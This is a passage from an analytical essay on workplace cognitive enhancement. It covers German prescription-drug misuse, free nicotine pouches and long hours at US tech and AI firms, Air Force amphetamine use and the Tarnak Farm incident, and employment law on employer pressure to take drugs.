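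The figures suggest that misuse would spread slowly from colleague to colleague. If 2.6% of workers misuse these drugs in a year and are spread evenly across workplaces, someone with nine colleagues has about a 21% chance of working with at least one of them, and would often not know it. Many users also stop. Of the 502 employees in the panel who had misused the drugs before the first wave, 399 reported no misuse in the following year. Some had probably stopped long before, but workers who felt they had to keep up with colleagues who used the drugs would find it harder to quit.

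If occupational physicians can overestimate regular use by as much as these figures suggest, office workers probably can too. False beliefs about how common the drugs are could therefore spread faster than the drugs themselves.

### Coping and competing

Milin and colleagues distinguish between people who take drugs to cope with stress or exhaustion and people who take them to function at their best under high expectations. The drugs German workers choose suggest that coping is more common. Among the users in DAK's survey, 60.6% had taken drugs for anxiety, nervousness or restlessness and 34% had taken antidepressants, while only about one in eight had taken something for daytime sleepiness.

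Most of these drugs would be strange choices for someone trying to outperform a colleague. Marschall and colleagues say that antidepressants work no better than a placebo in healthy people. Milin and colleagues say that benzodiazepines, a common type of anxiety drug, can slow reactions and cause dependence within a few weeks. Beta blockers do reduce the physical symptoms of stage fright, which may help in a job interview.

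In the Handelsblatt poll, 72% of those who had used prescription or illegal drugs gave tiredness as a reason, and 61% gave stress or pressure to perform. But the question covered everything they took, including coffee, so someone who had tried Ritalin once might have been giving her reasons for drinking coffee. Curiosity and pressure to perform predicted who used prescription or illegal drugs, but tiredness did not. The list of reasons didn't include getting ahead of colleagues.

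*Using an Adapted Job Demands–Resources Model* (2026) provides better evidence, from several waves of a survey of 7,705 German workers. Some job demands were associated with more stress, and some resources with less. More stress was associated with more use of legal and prescription drugs for enhancement. The use of illegal drugs didn't fit this pattern.

Some users seem to be competing. Four in ten users in DAK's survey took drugs for particular occasions, such as a presentation or an important negotiation, and male users mainly wanted to reach their professional goals more effectively. The overcommitted employees in the ENHANCE panel may also have been competing for approval.

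Employees who take drugs to cope may still be responding to competition, because competition may be what exhausts them. An analyst might stay until ten every night because her rival does, take modafinil to stay awake, and truthfully say in a survey that she was tired. AI could also exhaust employees, without any rivalry over drugs, if employers cut staff and the remaining staff have to check more work in the same hours.

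### Staffing, hours and stress training

The remedy depends on why workers take the drugs. If they want to outperform each other, an employer has to detect the drugs or reduce the rewards for outperforming colleagues. If they are exhausted, the employer can hire another person for the night shift or send people home earlier. Rested staff would also have less to gain from stimulants.

Milin and colleagues recommend treating drug use as an early warning that a job demands too much. They want employers to look at workloads, shift systems, expectations that staff always be reachable, and pressure to work while ill. The University of Erfurt, which took part in ENHANCE, mentions limits on overtime and stress training offered with health insurers. Training costs less than extra staff but doesn't reduce the workload.

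Researchers have not yet shown that any of these measures reduces drug use. The University of Erfurt lists the effect of stress training and healthier habits as an open question. Shorter hours might do less than their supporters expect, because weekly hours did not predict the use of prescription or illegal drugs in the Handelsblatt poll, and effort had no overall effect in the ENHANCE panel. Shorter hours would probably help overcommitted people most, as long as they didn't take the work home.

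Doctors could also help reduce this drug use, since more than half of the users in DAK's survey got their drugs on prescription. One in seven got them from friends, acquaintances or relatives, and one in twelve ordered them online without a prescription. Health insurers, and therefore everyone who pays premiums, probably cover some of the cost. A doctor who asks about working hours before prescribing could discover that the patient needs time off. But if the employer won't grant it, a patient who is refused a prescription may order the drugs online instead.

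## Nicotine pouches and long hours in technology firms

At a few American technology companies, employees can take nicotine pouches, a stimulant, from the office fridge without asking a doctor. A pouch is a small, tobacco-free bag of plant fiber, nicotine and flavoring that sits between the lip and the gum, where the nicotine passes into the blood. This case is the most relevant to enhancement under AI because companies involved in the AI boom are supplying the drug and hope that it makes people more productive.

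### What the firms did

Slashdot's *Tech Startups Are Handing Out Free Nicotine Pouches to Boost Productivity* reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal report that drew attention to the practice in December 2025. Two nicotine start-ups, Lucy and Sesh, made branded vending machines for the Washington offices of Palantir, which sells data analysis software, mainly to government agencies. Palantir pays to stock the machines, and employees and guests over 21 can take the pouches for free.

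Hello Patient, a start-up in Austin, Texas, makes AI software for healthcare communication. Its founder, Alex Cohen, noticed tins of Zyn, a leading pouch brand, on his engineers' desks. The engineers were very productive, and he wondered whether the pouches were part of the reason. When they asked him to buy some for the office, he did so at first as a joke, and posted a photo of a full drawer with the caption "We're hiring." The company now has a pouch fridge in its kitchen, and Cohen uses two or three pouches a day. He told the Journal that he had "accidentally got addicted", but later said in *Palantir and other tech companies are stocking offices with nicotine products* (Gioino, 2026) that he was exaggerating to be funny and uses pouches only at work. Cohen has ADHD and finds that nicotine helps him focus, so his own use is closer to self-treatment than to enhancement.

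Gioino writes that the pouches seem to be working, but cites no measure of output. Awesome Capital's *Tech startups hand out nicotine pouches as productivity perk* (2025) reposts a New York Post article, according to which Palantir claims that the free pouches pay for themselves. In the Journal's account, the company says only that it pays for the pouches, so the stronger claim may be a misreading.

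Nobody appears to have surveyed how many technology firms supply nicotine or how many of their employees use it. The best indication of demand comes from an interested party, a co-founder of the venture capital firm 8VC, which led a $40 million investment in the pouch company Sesh. According to Newser's *New Silicon Valley Office Accessory* (2025), this co-founder has a nicotine fridge and says that dozens of founders have asked how to get a vending machine. Fortune's *Forget vapes nicotine pouch startup Sesh raises 40 million* (2025) notes that 8VC is also the firm of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Palantir is therefore buying pouches from a company that its own co-founder's firm backs.

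### Twelve hours a day, six days a week

Some AI start-ups expect staff to work 72 hours a week, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on six days. The schedule, called "996", comes from Chinese technology firms. In 2021, a Chinese high court barred employers from compelling it. KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, a radio discussion, reports that some San Francisco employers have made it mandatory or use it to screen applicants. The journalist Lora Kelley attributed the trend partly to insecurity after several years of layoffs and partly to hopes of getting rich from AI. She also thought much of it was posturing to impress investors and recruits.

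Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, estimated on the same program that 40,000 to 60,000 more people in San Francisco were working weekends. He inferred this from takeout and delivery orders on company cards, so more generous meal policies could explain some of the increase. Ramp saw no similar increase in New York, Seattle or Miami.

Long hours have become less common across the United States. According to official figures compared in *Society Runs on Stimulants* (Heer, 2026), the share of people in nonagricultural jobs working 60 hours or more a week fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 6.3% in 2015 and 5.4% in 2025. The share working more than 40 hours fell from 27.9% to 21.6% between 2005 and 2025. These figures are compatible with those for the 60,000 people, who make up only about 0.04% of American workers. But they count against the claim that AI has already lengthened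 working hours across the whole country.

Work may also have become more intense without becoming longer. In *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, Schawbel (2026) argues that employers raise targets when AI saves time. His research firm and GoTo, a software company, surveyed 2,500 employees and IT managers in ten countries. Employees reported saving more than two hours a day with AI, yet 60% felt pressure to use it to be more productive, and 77% said AI-generated work took longer to review than human work. Schawbel also cites a survey in which 54% of managers said AI had raised expectations at work. Self-reported time savings are unreliable, and the companies behind such surveys often have something to sell. But if Schawbel is right, workers keep little of the extra output, and that is the condition under which enhancement leaves everyone worse off in the two-analyst game.

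Overseeing AI can itself be tiring. Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 1,500 full-time American employees in a range of industries about what workers have started to call "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from using AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* reports that "a meaningful share" described symptoms such as mental fog, headaches and slower decisions, particularly when they managed several AI systems at once. Many felt responsible for more work in the same hours. But workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks often reported less burnout. People who manage several AI systems may simply have more demanding jobs. The consultancy also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem that better management could fix.

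Fatigue of this kind could increase demand for stimulants, but the surveys don't establish that it has.

### What nicotine does for people who don't smoke

Nicotine probably improves attention slightly. *Effects of transdermal nicotine delivery on cognitive outcomes* (Majdi, Sadigh‐Eteghad and Gjedde, 2021) combined 31 publications on nicotine patches in 978 healthy non-smokers. The patches improved attention by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a placebo. The estimate for memory was 0.27, but the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain.

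The gain in attention from nicotine is about the size of methylphenidate's average effect, which was too small to justify taking the drug in the two-analyst game. But a free, legal pouch has far fewer immediate drawbacks, so an analyst who considered only the coming week might reasonably take one.

Heishman and colleagues (2010) reached a similar result from 41 placebo-controlled studies in *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*. They found that nicotine improved fine movement, attention, short-term memory and the speed of working memory by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. The participants were non-smokers or smokers who had gone no more than two hours without nicotine, so relief from withdrawal does not explain the gains. The studies date from 1994 to 2008, before Zyn went on sale in the United States, and provide little evidence about the pouches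 now used in offices.

Other researchers are more doubtful that nicotine improves cognition. Pasetes, Ling and Apollonio (2020), in *Cognitive performance effects of nicotine and industry affiliation*, found no consistent effect. They also found no link between results and industry funding, but thought they had probably underestimated its influence. The review *Chronic Cigarette Smoking* mentions several studies in which nicotine made non-smokers perform worse. Paul Newhouse, a Vanderbilt University professor whose work nicotine enthusiasts often cite, says in *Biohackers and wellness influencers are pushing nicotine as part of their 'stacks'* (Todd, 2026) that the drug is very unlikely to help people who are functioning normally. Newhouse has consulted for the nicotine research program of Philip Morris International, which owns Zyn, so he has no obvious reason to understate nicotine's benefits.

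Expectations in Silicon Valley are much higher. Peter Thiel, another co-founder of Palantir, said in 2023 that he suspected nicotine "raises your IQ 10 points", according to the Press Herald. Ten IQ points are two-thirds of a standard deviation, or nearly three times the gain in attention that Majdi and colleagues found.

### Dependence and health

Nicotine releases dopamine and adrenaline, which causes the first rush. Brian King, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tobacco center, told Todd that with regular use the brain adjusts until having nicotine in the blood feels normal. Users then find it harder to concentrate without it. *The Effect of Withdrawal and Intake of Nicotine on Smokers' Ability* describes marked lapses of attention in dependent people, which the next dose relieves.

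Withdrawal symptoms can start within 30 minutes of a dose, but *Chronic Cigarette Smoking* puts the usual onset of measurable effects on thinking at 8 to 12 hours. If this also applies to pouches, a dependent employee who takes her last one at nine in the evening will arrive at nine the next morning with impaired concentration. Her first pouch of the day will seem to sharpen her mind, but it may only restore the concentration she had before she ever tried nicotine. If both analysts become dependent, their odds are even again. Whoever quits first will do worse for a while, which makes this race harder to leave than one over a drug they take only occasionally.

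Nicotine also narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure and heart rate. In *Small pouches, but high nicotine doses*, a trial in 15 smokers, heart rate rose by 12 beats a minute with a 20 mg pouch, 25 with a 30 mg pouch and 27 with a cigarette. Every pouch irritated the mouth. Those doses are far above the 3 or 6 mg in many American pouches, but users can take many of the smaller ones. Cohen uses two or three a day, while a co-founder of Lucy told an interviewer that he sometimes uses 45. Zyn's owner says that a 3 mg pouch delivers about as much nicotine as a cigarette, which would make 45 equivalent to more than two packs.

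NPR's *Nicotine pouches can be marketed as 'lower risk' than cigarettes* (2026) reports that the FDA has allowed Zyn to advertise a lower risk of lung cancer, heart disease and several other illnesses for people who use it instead of cigarettes. That comparison is fair for smokers but doesn't apply to an engineer who has never smoked. Pouches have been on the American market for only about a decade, so it is too early to know whether they cause oral cancer. Cohen replied to critics that there is no conclusive evidence of long-term harm from low doses of nicotine, and that his own blood pressure and sleep are unaffected. The lack of conclusive evidence is not very reassuring, because there are hardly any long-term studies of pouches.

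### Race, fashion or marketing?

Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns of use.

| Explanation | Who would start using pouches | When use would fall |
|---|---|---|
| A race between workers | People whose rivals use them, especially where jobs are at risk, including some who would rather not | When rivals stop or layoffs ease |
| Fashion | People whose friends or favorite podcasters use them, whatever their job prospects | When another product becomes popular |
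| Marketing | People in any occupation who see the promotion or get free supplies | When promotion or free supply ends |
| A substitute for scarce stimulants | People who can no longer get Adderall | When pharmacies have enough again |

None of the users quoted in these reports says they felt they had to keep up with anyone. The events at Hello Patient look a little like a race, since Cohen copied people who seemed to be doing well, but he was the boss of those people rather than their competitor.

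Marketing is a better-supported explanation for the growth in pouch use. *Nicotine pouches surge in popularity* (Mizell and Stabile, 2026) reports that monthly sales in the United States rose from $145.5 million in January 2023 to $510.5 million in August 2025. *Global sales of nicotine pouches increase six-fold* (Griffin, 2026) reports that researchers blame the worldwide growth on aggressive promotion by tobacco companies. Technology workers are too few to explain sales on this scale. Use is also rising among teenagers, who are not competing for career advancement. The share of American pupils in their last year of school who had ever tried a pouch rose from 6.8% in 2024 to 10.0% in 2025.

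Marketing can also create competitive pressure by persuading workers that pouches give their users an advantage. Lucy sells a brand called Excel to technology and finance workers, with a half-joking slogan about "the relentless pursuit of shareholder value". Pouch makers say that they can't legally claim a productivity benefit, but they can put a branded machine in the offices of a well-known software company and leave people to infer one.

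Injected peptides are a stronger case of fashion. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some, like the weight-loss drug Ozempic, are proven medicines. The Standard's *Everyone has a Chinese peptide dealer now* describes technology workers in San Francisco who inject much less proven ones. They buy them from Chinese dealers in vials labeled as not for human use. Superpower, a health start-up with about 150 employees, offers free shots at its Friday breakfast, which 20 to 30 people attend. As with Cohen's pouches, a founder says it began as a joke. One founder spends $5,000 a month on his own supply. Some peptides, such as Semax, are reputed to improve cognition, but users mostly want to lose weight, heal injuries or boost immunity, and Superpower's shots have included an "immune booster". Buyers can't be sure what they are injecting. When a testing company checked six vials of a weight-loss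 peptide from one vendor, five contained none of it.

Pouch sales took off after the shortage of ADHD medication began in 2022, which fits the idea that pouches replaced prescription stimulants but fits the other explanations equally well. Many users are replacing other tobacco products or e-cigarettes. Rutgers' *Nicotine pouches may offer path to reduced tobacco harm* reports that adult use is highest among people who recently gave up one of these. Michael Fiore, a tobacco researcher at the University of Wisconsin, suspects that most technology workers did not use nicotine before, but he offers no data.

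Marketing and fashion therefore seem the most likely main causes, while long hours give people a reason to try the product. A survey could test this by asking employees whether they used nicotine before they joined the firm, whether they had lost access to a stimulant, and whether they would stop if their colleagues did. Palantir could also compare its Washington staff with staff in offices that have no machine. Assigning machines to offices at random would give a clearer answer, but an ethics committee would probably not approve handing out an addictive drug for a study.

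### Who pays

An employee who leaves, or whose job goes to AI, loses the employer's free pouches but is still dependent on nicotine. One brand that Todd describes costs $34.95 for a three-pack. If nicotine damages an employee's heart, she may not need treatment until decades later, when another employer's insurer or a public program will pay most of the bill. A firm that supplies pouches therefore bears few of the long-term costs and has little financial reason to ask how many of its staff did not use nicotine when they were hired.

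American regulators have focused on sellers. The federal minimum age to buy nicotine products is 21. In February 2026 Zyn and on! were the only pouches with FDA authorization, so the Lucy and Sesh products in Palantir's machines lacked it. The agency can send warning letters, seek injunctions or seize unauthorized products, but it has a large backlog of applications, and companies keep selling while they wait. San Francisco, which bans flavored tobacco products, reached a $1 million settlement with Lucy in January 2026 because online retailers were shipping its pouches to residents. Employers could reduce use more easily by no longer giving the pouches away and by letting staff go home before 9 p.m.

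## Stimulants for military pilots and the law on employer pressure

The US Air Force prescribes amphetamine to pilots on long missions, the clearest case of an employer supplying a cognitive enhancer. A technology firm that stocks nicotine pouches leaves the choice to its staff, but the commander and doctor who offer an Air Force pilot amphetamine also help decide whether that pilot flies.

### How a pilot gets the pills

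Military pilots' use of stimulants goes back at least to the Vietnam War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025). Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm* (2014), which reprints long extracts from the New York Times, reports that in 1992 the Air Force's chief of staff told its doctors to stop dispensing amphetamine, and that the service brought it back in 1996. All the American services now allow dextroamphetamine for selected aviators, and the Air Force also allows modafinil.

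*Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), an Air Force news story, describes the procedure for giving pilots stimulant pills during the war in Afghanistan. A pilot first took a test dose on the ground, and the results went into the pilot's medical record. Before a long mission, the pilot consulted the commander and the flight surgeon (a doctor who looks after aircrew) and chose whether to carry the pills, then decided in the air whether to take one. Each dose was 5 or 10 mg and lasted about four hours. According to the extracts in Go Flight Medicine, flight surgeons could prescribe the pills only for flights of over 8 hours by a lone fighter pilot or over 12 hours by a two-person bomber crew. Pilots had to return any pills they didn't use.

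Crews of tankers and transport aircraft got no stimulants, because commanders could put extra pilots on board. Stimulants were therefore a substitute for extra pilots in aircraft that had no room for them. Few civilian employers could justify stimulants this way, since a hospital or an office can usually bring in another person.

Accounts differ on what happened to pilots who refused stimulants. Elliott quotes a colonel who said carrying the pills was advisable but up to the pilot. Rave.ca reposted a news story in which a pilot's lawyer said the Air Force grounded those who refused, while a spokeswoman said use was voluntary. Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002) relays a British newspaper's claim that a pilot who refused could be kept off a mission.

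The consent form that pilots signed largely reconciles these accounts. It stated that taking Dexedrine, a brand of dextroamphetamine, was voluntary and that the Air Force would not punish refusal. But it added that a commander, on a flight surgeon's advice, might find pilots unfit for a particular mission if they refused the drug. Air Force officials similarly told the New York Times that pilots did not have to take the pills, but that agreeing to carry them could count toward approval to fly.

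### What the pills did for tired pilots

In three studies in the 1990s, researchers kept helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours and asked them to hold their altitude or speed while turning, climbing and descending. Two of the studies used simulators and one used real flights. In all three, pilots flew better an hour after taking 10 mg of Dexedrine than after a placebo, and they felt more alert. Researchers at Columbia University found that similar doses brought people who had just switched between night and day shifts back to their rested level of performance.

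These results are better than those from the trials in rested adults, and the task was much closer to the real job. But holding an altitude tests steadiness and attention, and doing it well is weak evidence that a tired pilot on amphetamine can tell an enemy from an ally. The studies also compared tired pilots with other tired pilots, so they don't show that the drug is as good as a night's sleep.

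The Air Force often justified the pills with accident statistics. Elliott reports that fatigue contributed to 391 of its aircraft accidents between 1991 and 2002. Those statistics show a need for some remedy, but showing that stimulants reduce accidents would require comparing accident rates on similar missions with and without the drug. A general's statement that the pills had never caused a mishap doesn't establish their effect on accidents either, because investigators can rarely tell what a drug did to one person's judgment.

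Stimulant use was common among U.S. pilots in the Gulf War. Afterward, the Air Force sent an anonymous survey to the fighter squadrons that had taken part, and 464 pilots replied, about 43% of those asked. The U.S. Department of Defense (1996) reported that 65% had taken the pills during Desert Shield, the build-up before the war, and 57% during the war itself. Of those who took them during the war, 17% did so routinely (about one in ten of all respondents), 58% occasionally and 25% only once.

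The share of pilots who used stimulants ranged from 3% in one unit to 96% in another, and was higher in units that flew long combat patrols. According to the survey's summary, use closely followed the demands of the mission and the pilot's fatigue. Pilots seem to have used stimulants more to cope with their work than to compete, although commanders and squadron habits may also have differed between units.

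*NAVY* (2003), a Military.com article, reports that Navy pilots, by contrast, had used the pills only three times in the two years they had been allowed to, and otherwise relied on coffee and cola. The two services fly different missions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fatigue alone doesn't determine how many pilots take stimulants, and that an employer's attitude matters a great deal.

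The long-term harm to pilots is unclear. Scientists quoted in the New York Times thought pilots were less likely to become dependent if they took the drug only on deployment and under medical supervision. But in 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed the effect on aviators' risk of substance abuse as a question for Congress.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16s were flying back from a patrol over Afghanistan when their pilots saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. Canadian soldiers were practicing with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm. Major Harry Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon. The controller told him to stand by and then to hold fire. Schmidt said he was acting in self-defense and dropped a 500-pound bomb, which killed four Canadians and injured eight. Both he and the lead pilot, Major William Umbach, had taken stimulants,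 which pilots call "go pills."

#### What the investigators found

A joint American and Canadian board found that the two pilots caused the incident by failing to exercise flight discipline (Kozaryn, 2002, *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*). It also found that failings in their immediate command contributed.

A separate Canadian inquiry, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002), also found that the pilots' actions were the primary cause. It traced the error to Schmidt's belief that soldiers firing along the ground were shooting at the aircraft. He then failed to mark the target properly, so he couldn't give the controllers the coordinates that might have let them match it to the exercise. The squadron's mission planning had also filtered out information about the range, and the crew of the control aircraft didn't know about it either. The board's redacted public summary doesn't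 mention drugs.

#### What the defense argued

The pilots' lawyers argued that nobody had warned the two men about the exercise and that they had responded reasonably to an apparent attack. They also argued that if the pilots had shown poor judgment, the Air Force was to blame because it had pressured them to take a drug that impaired their judgment. Schmidt later said that the Air Force gave out the pills "like they were nothing" and that the base pharmacy had supplied them in plastic bags.

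Experts disagreed about the drug's effect. Charles Schuster, a former head of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that a dose of 5 to 10 mg would improve performance if it did anything, and he blamed lack of sleep instead. Jon Morgenstern, an addiction researcher at Columbia University, thought amphetamine might have made the pilots feel more threatened.

No court settled the question. The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and assault, but the officer who heard the evidence advised against a court-martial. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. Schmidt first demanded a court-martial, then asked for a hearing before a general instead, according to Air Force Magazine's *"Friendly Fire" Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004). The general found him guilty of dereliction of duty and fined him $5,672, the most the procedure allowed. Schmidt's published reprimand blamed arrogance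 and impatience rather than amphetamine.

The general who led the American investigation testified that no other aircraft in the Afghan campaign had attacked immediately after seeing ground fire. If many of those pilots had also taken go pills, the drug alone can't have been enough to cause the bombing at Tarnak Farm, though it might have contributed. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that stimulants are dangerous in a cockpit, but it doesn't suggest that they are safe either.

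### Is consent free when refusing costs the mission?

Chatham House (2020) doubts that soldiers can easily give free and informed consent to performance-enhancing drugs, because working in a hierarchy and in close-knit teams is likely to make them feel coerced. CNAS (2018), an American defense think tank, also considers service members vulnerable to real or perceived pressure from commanders, but thinks good procedures can deal with the problem.

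The Air Force's rule has a reasonable defense. A pilot who can't stay awake for ten hours is a danger to others, so a commander who grounds that pilot is responding to the fatigue, not punishing the pilot for refusing the drug. The defense works if the commander judges each pilot's fitness individually and a rested pilot can decline the pills without losing the flight. It is much weaker if the mission is too long for anyone to fly safely without a stimulant, because the planners have then made the drug a requirement, regardless of the consent form's wording.

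In the game with two analysts, such a rule can make a useless drug worth taking. Suppose the drug doesn't improve their work, but the boss lowers the chance of promotion by 10 points for anyone who refuses it. Each analyst gains 6 by avoiding that penalty and loses 5 by taking the drug, so both take it.

A right to refuse stimulants is more useful when there is an easy alternative, such as a later flight or a second pilot. Chatham House would permit the drugs when lives are at stake, when a mission is strategically exceptional, or when the drug only restores normal performance. It adds that they must not become routine or excuse poor planning. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. In a 2018 survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, 64.3% of active-duty service members slept less than the recommended seven hours or otherwise fell short of the federal standard for enough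 sleep. Stimulants can help a tired pilot complete a flight, but they don't fix schedules that leave most of the force short of sleep.

### Would surgeons have a duty to enhance?

If a pilot should take a stimulant to avoid killing people by mistake, perhaps a surgeon should too. According to *Do we need enhancement?* (McCredie, 2012), four British academies predicted in a 2012 report on enhancement and work that there would be pressure to permit, encourage or even oblige doctors and transport workers to use enhancements that made other people safer. The academies were forecasting what the public might demand and did not endorse such a duty.

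Some surgeons have taken the idea further, comparing stimulants with handwashing in a Journal of Surgical Research article that Maslen and colleagues quote. Hospitals already force surgeons to wash their hands, set their rest periods and forbid them certain drugs, all to protect patients. These surgeons ask why a hospital could not also require a drug that reduced errors.

Vaccination is a better comparison than handwashing, which changes nothing inside the surgeon's body. Many hospitals require vaccination, so people accept that an employer can sometimes demand a medical intervention to protect patients. But vaccines have well-measured risks, and hospitals don't use them to keep staff working longer.

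Maslen and colleagues object that making someone take a psychoactive drug overrides their right to decide what happens to their body and mind, and so needs a compelling justification. The evidence doesn't provide one yet. The emergency doctors in the modafinil trial that the surgeons' article mentions did non-medical tasks after a night shift. Maslen and colleagues think a legal duty for surgeons is unlikely, particularly while the risk of dependence is uncertain, but they don't rule out a requirement in life-saving jobs if a drug proved very safe and effective.

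A drug that helped every tired surgeon could still harm patients if hospitals responded by scheduling more operations with tired surgeons. In an invented example, surgeons make a serious error in 1% of operations when rested, 2% when tired and 1.5% when tired but on a stimulant. If surgeons are tired for 20 of every 100 operations, they make 1.2 errors on average without the drug and 1.1 with it. But if the hospital relies on the drug to schedule 50 tired operations instead of 20, errors rise to 1.25. Patients would do best if the hospital hired another surgeon so that nobody had to operate tired, which would bring errors down to 1.

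Doctors may feel pressure to take stimulants even when they have no formal duty to do so. In *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors*, Beyer, Staunton and Moodley (2014) discuss South Africa, where newly qualified doctors often work long hours in rural hospitals and have many patients each. They see a case for enhancement, because a doctor who concentrates better helps patients as well as her own career. But they warn that proof of a benefit could lead to explicit or implicit coercion of doctors.

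Airline pilots are the hardest case for anyone who believes in a duty to enhance, because they are responsible for hundreds of lives, yet American regulations forbid them to use stimulants at all. The National Academies attribute the ban to safety concerns and to the lack of adequate policies for supervising the drugs' use. Regulators instead limit pilots' hours and require rest. If this works for pilots, who could kill everyone on board by falling asleep, it should usually work for hospital staff.

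### What the law offers civilian workers

#### The United States

No federal statute specifically forbids a private employer to require cognitive enhancement. Workers have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

Drug law is probably the most useful legal protection against employer pressure to take stimulants. Amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil are controlled substances, so an employer who handed them out without a prescription would commit a crime. It does not protect workers from pressure to use caffeine or nicotine.

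The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with at least 15 staff from requiring a medical examination, or asking questions likely to reveal a disability, unless these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule also protects employees who have no disability. Asking all staff which prescription drugs they take would usually break it, although an airline may ask its pilots about drugs that affect flying. A firm that wanted all its staff to take modafinil would therefore have trouble checking who complied.

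The Act is less help to a healthy person who doesn't want the drug, because being unenhanced is not a disability. An analyst with a heart condition could ask for an exemption as a reasonable accommodation, and other laws may protect someone with a religious objection. But in most states an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and that includes refusing to take a stimulant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal officials interpreted equal employment laws as allowing employers to require vaccination, with similar exemptions.

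Safety law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Requiring staff to take amphetamines might violate this duty, but stocking the office kitchen with nicotine pouches probably would not, because any harm is slow and staff choose whether to use them.

#### The European Union

European law starts from the more helpful principle, set out in the 1989 framework directive on health and safety, that employers must adapt the work to the individual. Giving workers drugs so that they can fit a schedule would do the opposite. Data protection law treats health information as sensitive, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to share it with an employer.

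The Working Time Directive also limits long hours, one reason people take stimulants, by capping the average working week at 48 hours. The 72-hour schedule at some American AI start-ups would therefore be illegal by default. But member states can let individual workers opt out of the cap, and working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. leaves more than the 11 hours of daily rest the directive requires. In a country with a broad opt-out, a 72-hour week could be legal for workers who agreed in writing to opt out.

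Drug testing is less settled. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, lists specific laws on workplace testing only in Ireland, Finland and Norway, which is outside the EU. It also notes that tests detect a drug's breakdown products and can't show whether someone is impaired at the time.

Neither legal system does much about indirect coercion. If an analyst loses a promotion to a rival who took Adderall, the employer has rewarded better work and broken no law, and may not know about the drug.

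### Appel's proposal

In *When the boss turns pusher* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2008), the American bioethicist Jacob Appel proposed a way to close part of this gap. He wanted lawmakers to let people enhance themselves but forbid employers and insurers from discriminating against those who choose not to. The table applies this rule to practices an office worker might face.

| What the employer does | Would the rule stop it? |
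|---|---|
| Dismisses an analyst for refusing modafinil | Yes |
| Rejects applicants who say they wouldn't take it | Yes, if they can prove that was the reason |
| Sets targets that few people can meet in normal hours | Probably not |
| Promotes the most productive analyst, who takes Adderall | No |
| Puts free nicotine pouches in the kitchen | No |

The rule would mainly protect against direct coercion, which is rare outside the armed forces. It would remove the extra penalty in the example of the useless drug, but it would not change the original game, because both analysts in that game took the stimulant without any instruction from their employer.

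It would also be difficult to prove that an employer passed over someone for refusing a drug, because the employer can usually give another reason. The Working Time Directive already bars employers from penalizing workers who similarly refuse to opt out of its 48-hour cap, but a worker who refuses may still look less committed than a colleague who signs.

Workers are harder to protect in jobs that affect public safety. A strict rule against employer pressure would stop a commander from grounding a pilot who refused go pills on a mission that nobody could fly safely without them. A safety exception, like the one Greely and his colleagues favored, would let the commander ground the pilot, but it would remove the protection from pilots and surgeons, the workers most likely to need it.

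Even so, the proposal seems worth adopting. It would place almost no burden on honest employers, and such a law is easier to pass before any industry depends on the practice.

### Change the work or regulate the drug

Like the British academies, OSHwiki warns that managers may treat drugs as a solution to problems that better schedules and proper breaks could solve. It adds that enhanced staff could come to seem normal, and that workplaces could then become less tolerant of older or disabled colleagues. It recommends that employers identify and change the conditions that lead people to take the drugs.

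OSHwiki also identifies a flaw in ordinary workplace drug policies, which are written for drug use that happens outside work and makes people worse at their jobs. An employee who takes modafinil to finish a report fits neither description, and her manager may quietly approve.

In *Are Better Workers Also Better Humans?*, Pustovrh, Mali and Arnaldi link this directly to automation. They predict that machines able to replace workers, and a growing number of job seekers, will increase competition and raise employers' expectations. Enhancement then looks like a way to adapt people to the workplace. If they are right, the European principle of adapting the work to the person will come under the most strain when workers are least able to insist on it.

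Other proposals would regulate the drug instead. Beyer and colleagues argue that supplying stimulants under medical supervision would be safer than the illicit trade, because doctors could screen for heart problems and watch for addiction. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević has suggested making stimulants legally available to healthy adults while discouraging their use with taxes, fees and licensing conditions.

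These two aims conflict in the analysts' game. If medical supervision reduces the drug's cost from 5 to 3, each user is better off, but the drug is now worth taking if it improves the odds by 5 percentage points rather than 8, so more people will want it. A tax can offset this. Since the drug adds 12 to an analyst's expected winnings and now costs 3, neither analyst would take it if the tax were more than 9.

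A tax that is too low makes the analysts worse off. At 4, both still take the drug, and each ends up with 23 instead of 27, with the difference going to the government. A flat tax would also burden low earners most, and in Germany they are more likely than others to use prescription drugs for performance. A worker could avoid both the tax and the license by getting the drug from a willing doctor or a friend with spare pills.

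### Whether pressure is the same as coercion

All these proposals assume that pressure to keep up is a problem. A common objection is that every useful skill creates such pressure. Once most people could read, those who couldn't had trouble finding office work. Spreadsheets put similar pressure on accountants who preferred paper, and AI tools are creating it now. Nobody thinks a colleague who learns to use a spreadsheet is coercing the rest of the office.

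The usual answer is that drugs, unlike spreadsheets, put the body at risk. Maslen and colleagues similarly say that what we can legitimately require of people depends on the risks we can require them to take. By this standard, pressure to take amphetamine every day is serious in a way that pressure to drink coffee is not.

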